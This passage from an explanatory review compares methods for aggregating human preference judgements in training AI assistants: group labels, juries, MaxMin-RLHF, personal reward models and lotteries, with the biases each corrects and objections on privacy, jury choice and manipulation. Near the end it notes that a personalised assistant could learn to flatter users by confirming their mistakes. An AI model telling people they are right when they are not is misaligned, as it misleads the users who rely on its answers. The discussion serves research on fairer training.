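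It is less certain that the groups disagree as much as the data suggests. LMArena records no demographics, so Khalaf and colleagues grouped its votes by the language of the prompt, which mixes differences between people with differences in what they asked. The pair of models with the most disagreement, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, had only 5 votes on Chinese prompts, 10 on Russian and 17 on Polish. Khalaf and colleagues grouped HUMAINE's voters by ethnicity and politics, but not by age, where Petrova and colleagues had found the largest differences.

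### Which biases these methods correct

The table lists what each method corrects and what it needs besides the judgements themselves.

| Method | Composition bias | Contribution-frequency bias | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupAnno | No | No | Annotator identifiers and group labels |
| Multi-annotator model with a jury | Yes, for groups with enough members in the pool | Mostly, since each juror has one seat | Annotator identifiers, and group labels to fill the seats |
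| MaxMin-RLHF | Partly | Between groups only | Annotator identifiers and an assumed number of groups |
| Group robust preference optimisation | Partly | Between groups only | A group label for every comparison and every user |
| Individual reward models | For users who make enough comparisons | Partly | Several comparisons from each annotator and each user |
| Maximal lottery | No | No | None |
| Robust lottery | Partly | Between groups only | A group label for every vote |

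Methods that protect the worst-off group only partly correct composition bias. They stop a large group from outvoting a small one, but they don't target the population's average, so a developer who wants the assistant to reflect public opinion proportionally would need weights or a jury.

They also let heavy contributors dominate within each group. If one woman supplied 1,000 of the 1,200 comparisons by women, the reward model for women would mostly reflect her preferences. Even a jury with equal seats doesn't entirely remove this effect, because prolific annotators have the most influence on the shared parts of the model. Developers could reduce it by also weighting each person's comparisons by 1/n, where n is the number that person supplied.

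None of these methods can recover the views of people missing from the annotator pool. In Gordon and colleagues' study, some moderators asked for more jurors with a particular combination of traits than the dataset contained, and the researchers had to drop those seats, about 4% on average. Their interface rejects such requests and displays a message to collect more data. A reward model with an input for personal tastes produces a score for any user without such a warning, even if the user resembles nobody in its training data.

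### Objections to group labels and personalisation

Group labels can encourage the ecological fallacy, such as treating one woman on a jury as representative of all women. Gordon and colleagues reply that they model individuals, and that their software shows where each juror's opinion falls within the juror's group. This defense doesn't apply to methods that learn one reward model per group. Fixed categories may also fit some people badly, or miss the trait that matters. MaxMin-RLHF avoids fixed categories by grouping people according to their choices, but this makes it hard to explain to the public whom each group represents.

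Demographic labels also put annotators' privacy at risk. Gordon and colleagues note that traits such as sexual orientation are useful for composing a jury but highly private, and that someone could recover them by linking datasets. They suggest warning annotators about this risk and studying differential privacy as a safeguard. The noise it adds would most distort estimates for small groups, which the labels are meant to protect.

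A platform that picks its own jury could exclude a relevant group or seat racists, then blame the jury for its decisions. Gordon and colleagues answer that ordinary training also involves choosing whose views prevail, but the choice is hidden. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let the people affected challenge it, and they insist that the organisation remains responsible for the outcome. Publishing the composition wouldn't stop a platform from choosing badly, but it would give outsiders something specific to object to.

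Keeping minority views separate can also make a model easier to manipulate. Mokhberian and colleagues warn that a coordinated, malicious minority could have more sway over their model than over one that follows the most prolific annotators. They think the benefit of including everyone far outweighs this risk, but they did not test it. The risk is probably greatest for methods that protect the worst-off group, since a few accounts that act alike and object to everything could become that group.

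A personalised assistant could also learn from someone's choices to confirm their mistakes, because people may prefer to hear that they are right. Developers could limit personal reward models to matters of taste, such as tone and length, and judge factual accuracy by a common standard. That would work well for the blunt and warm advice about a presentation, where both answers were sensible. It wouldn't settle political or religious questions, where people disagree about what is taste and what is fact. Personalisation also can't help when one decision has to apply to everyone, such as whether to remove a comment from a website.
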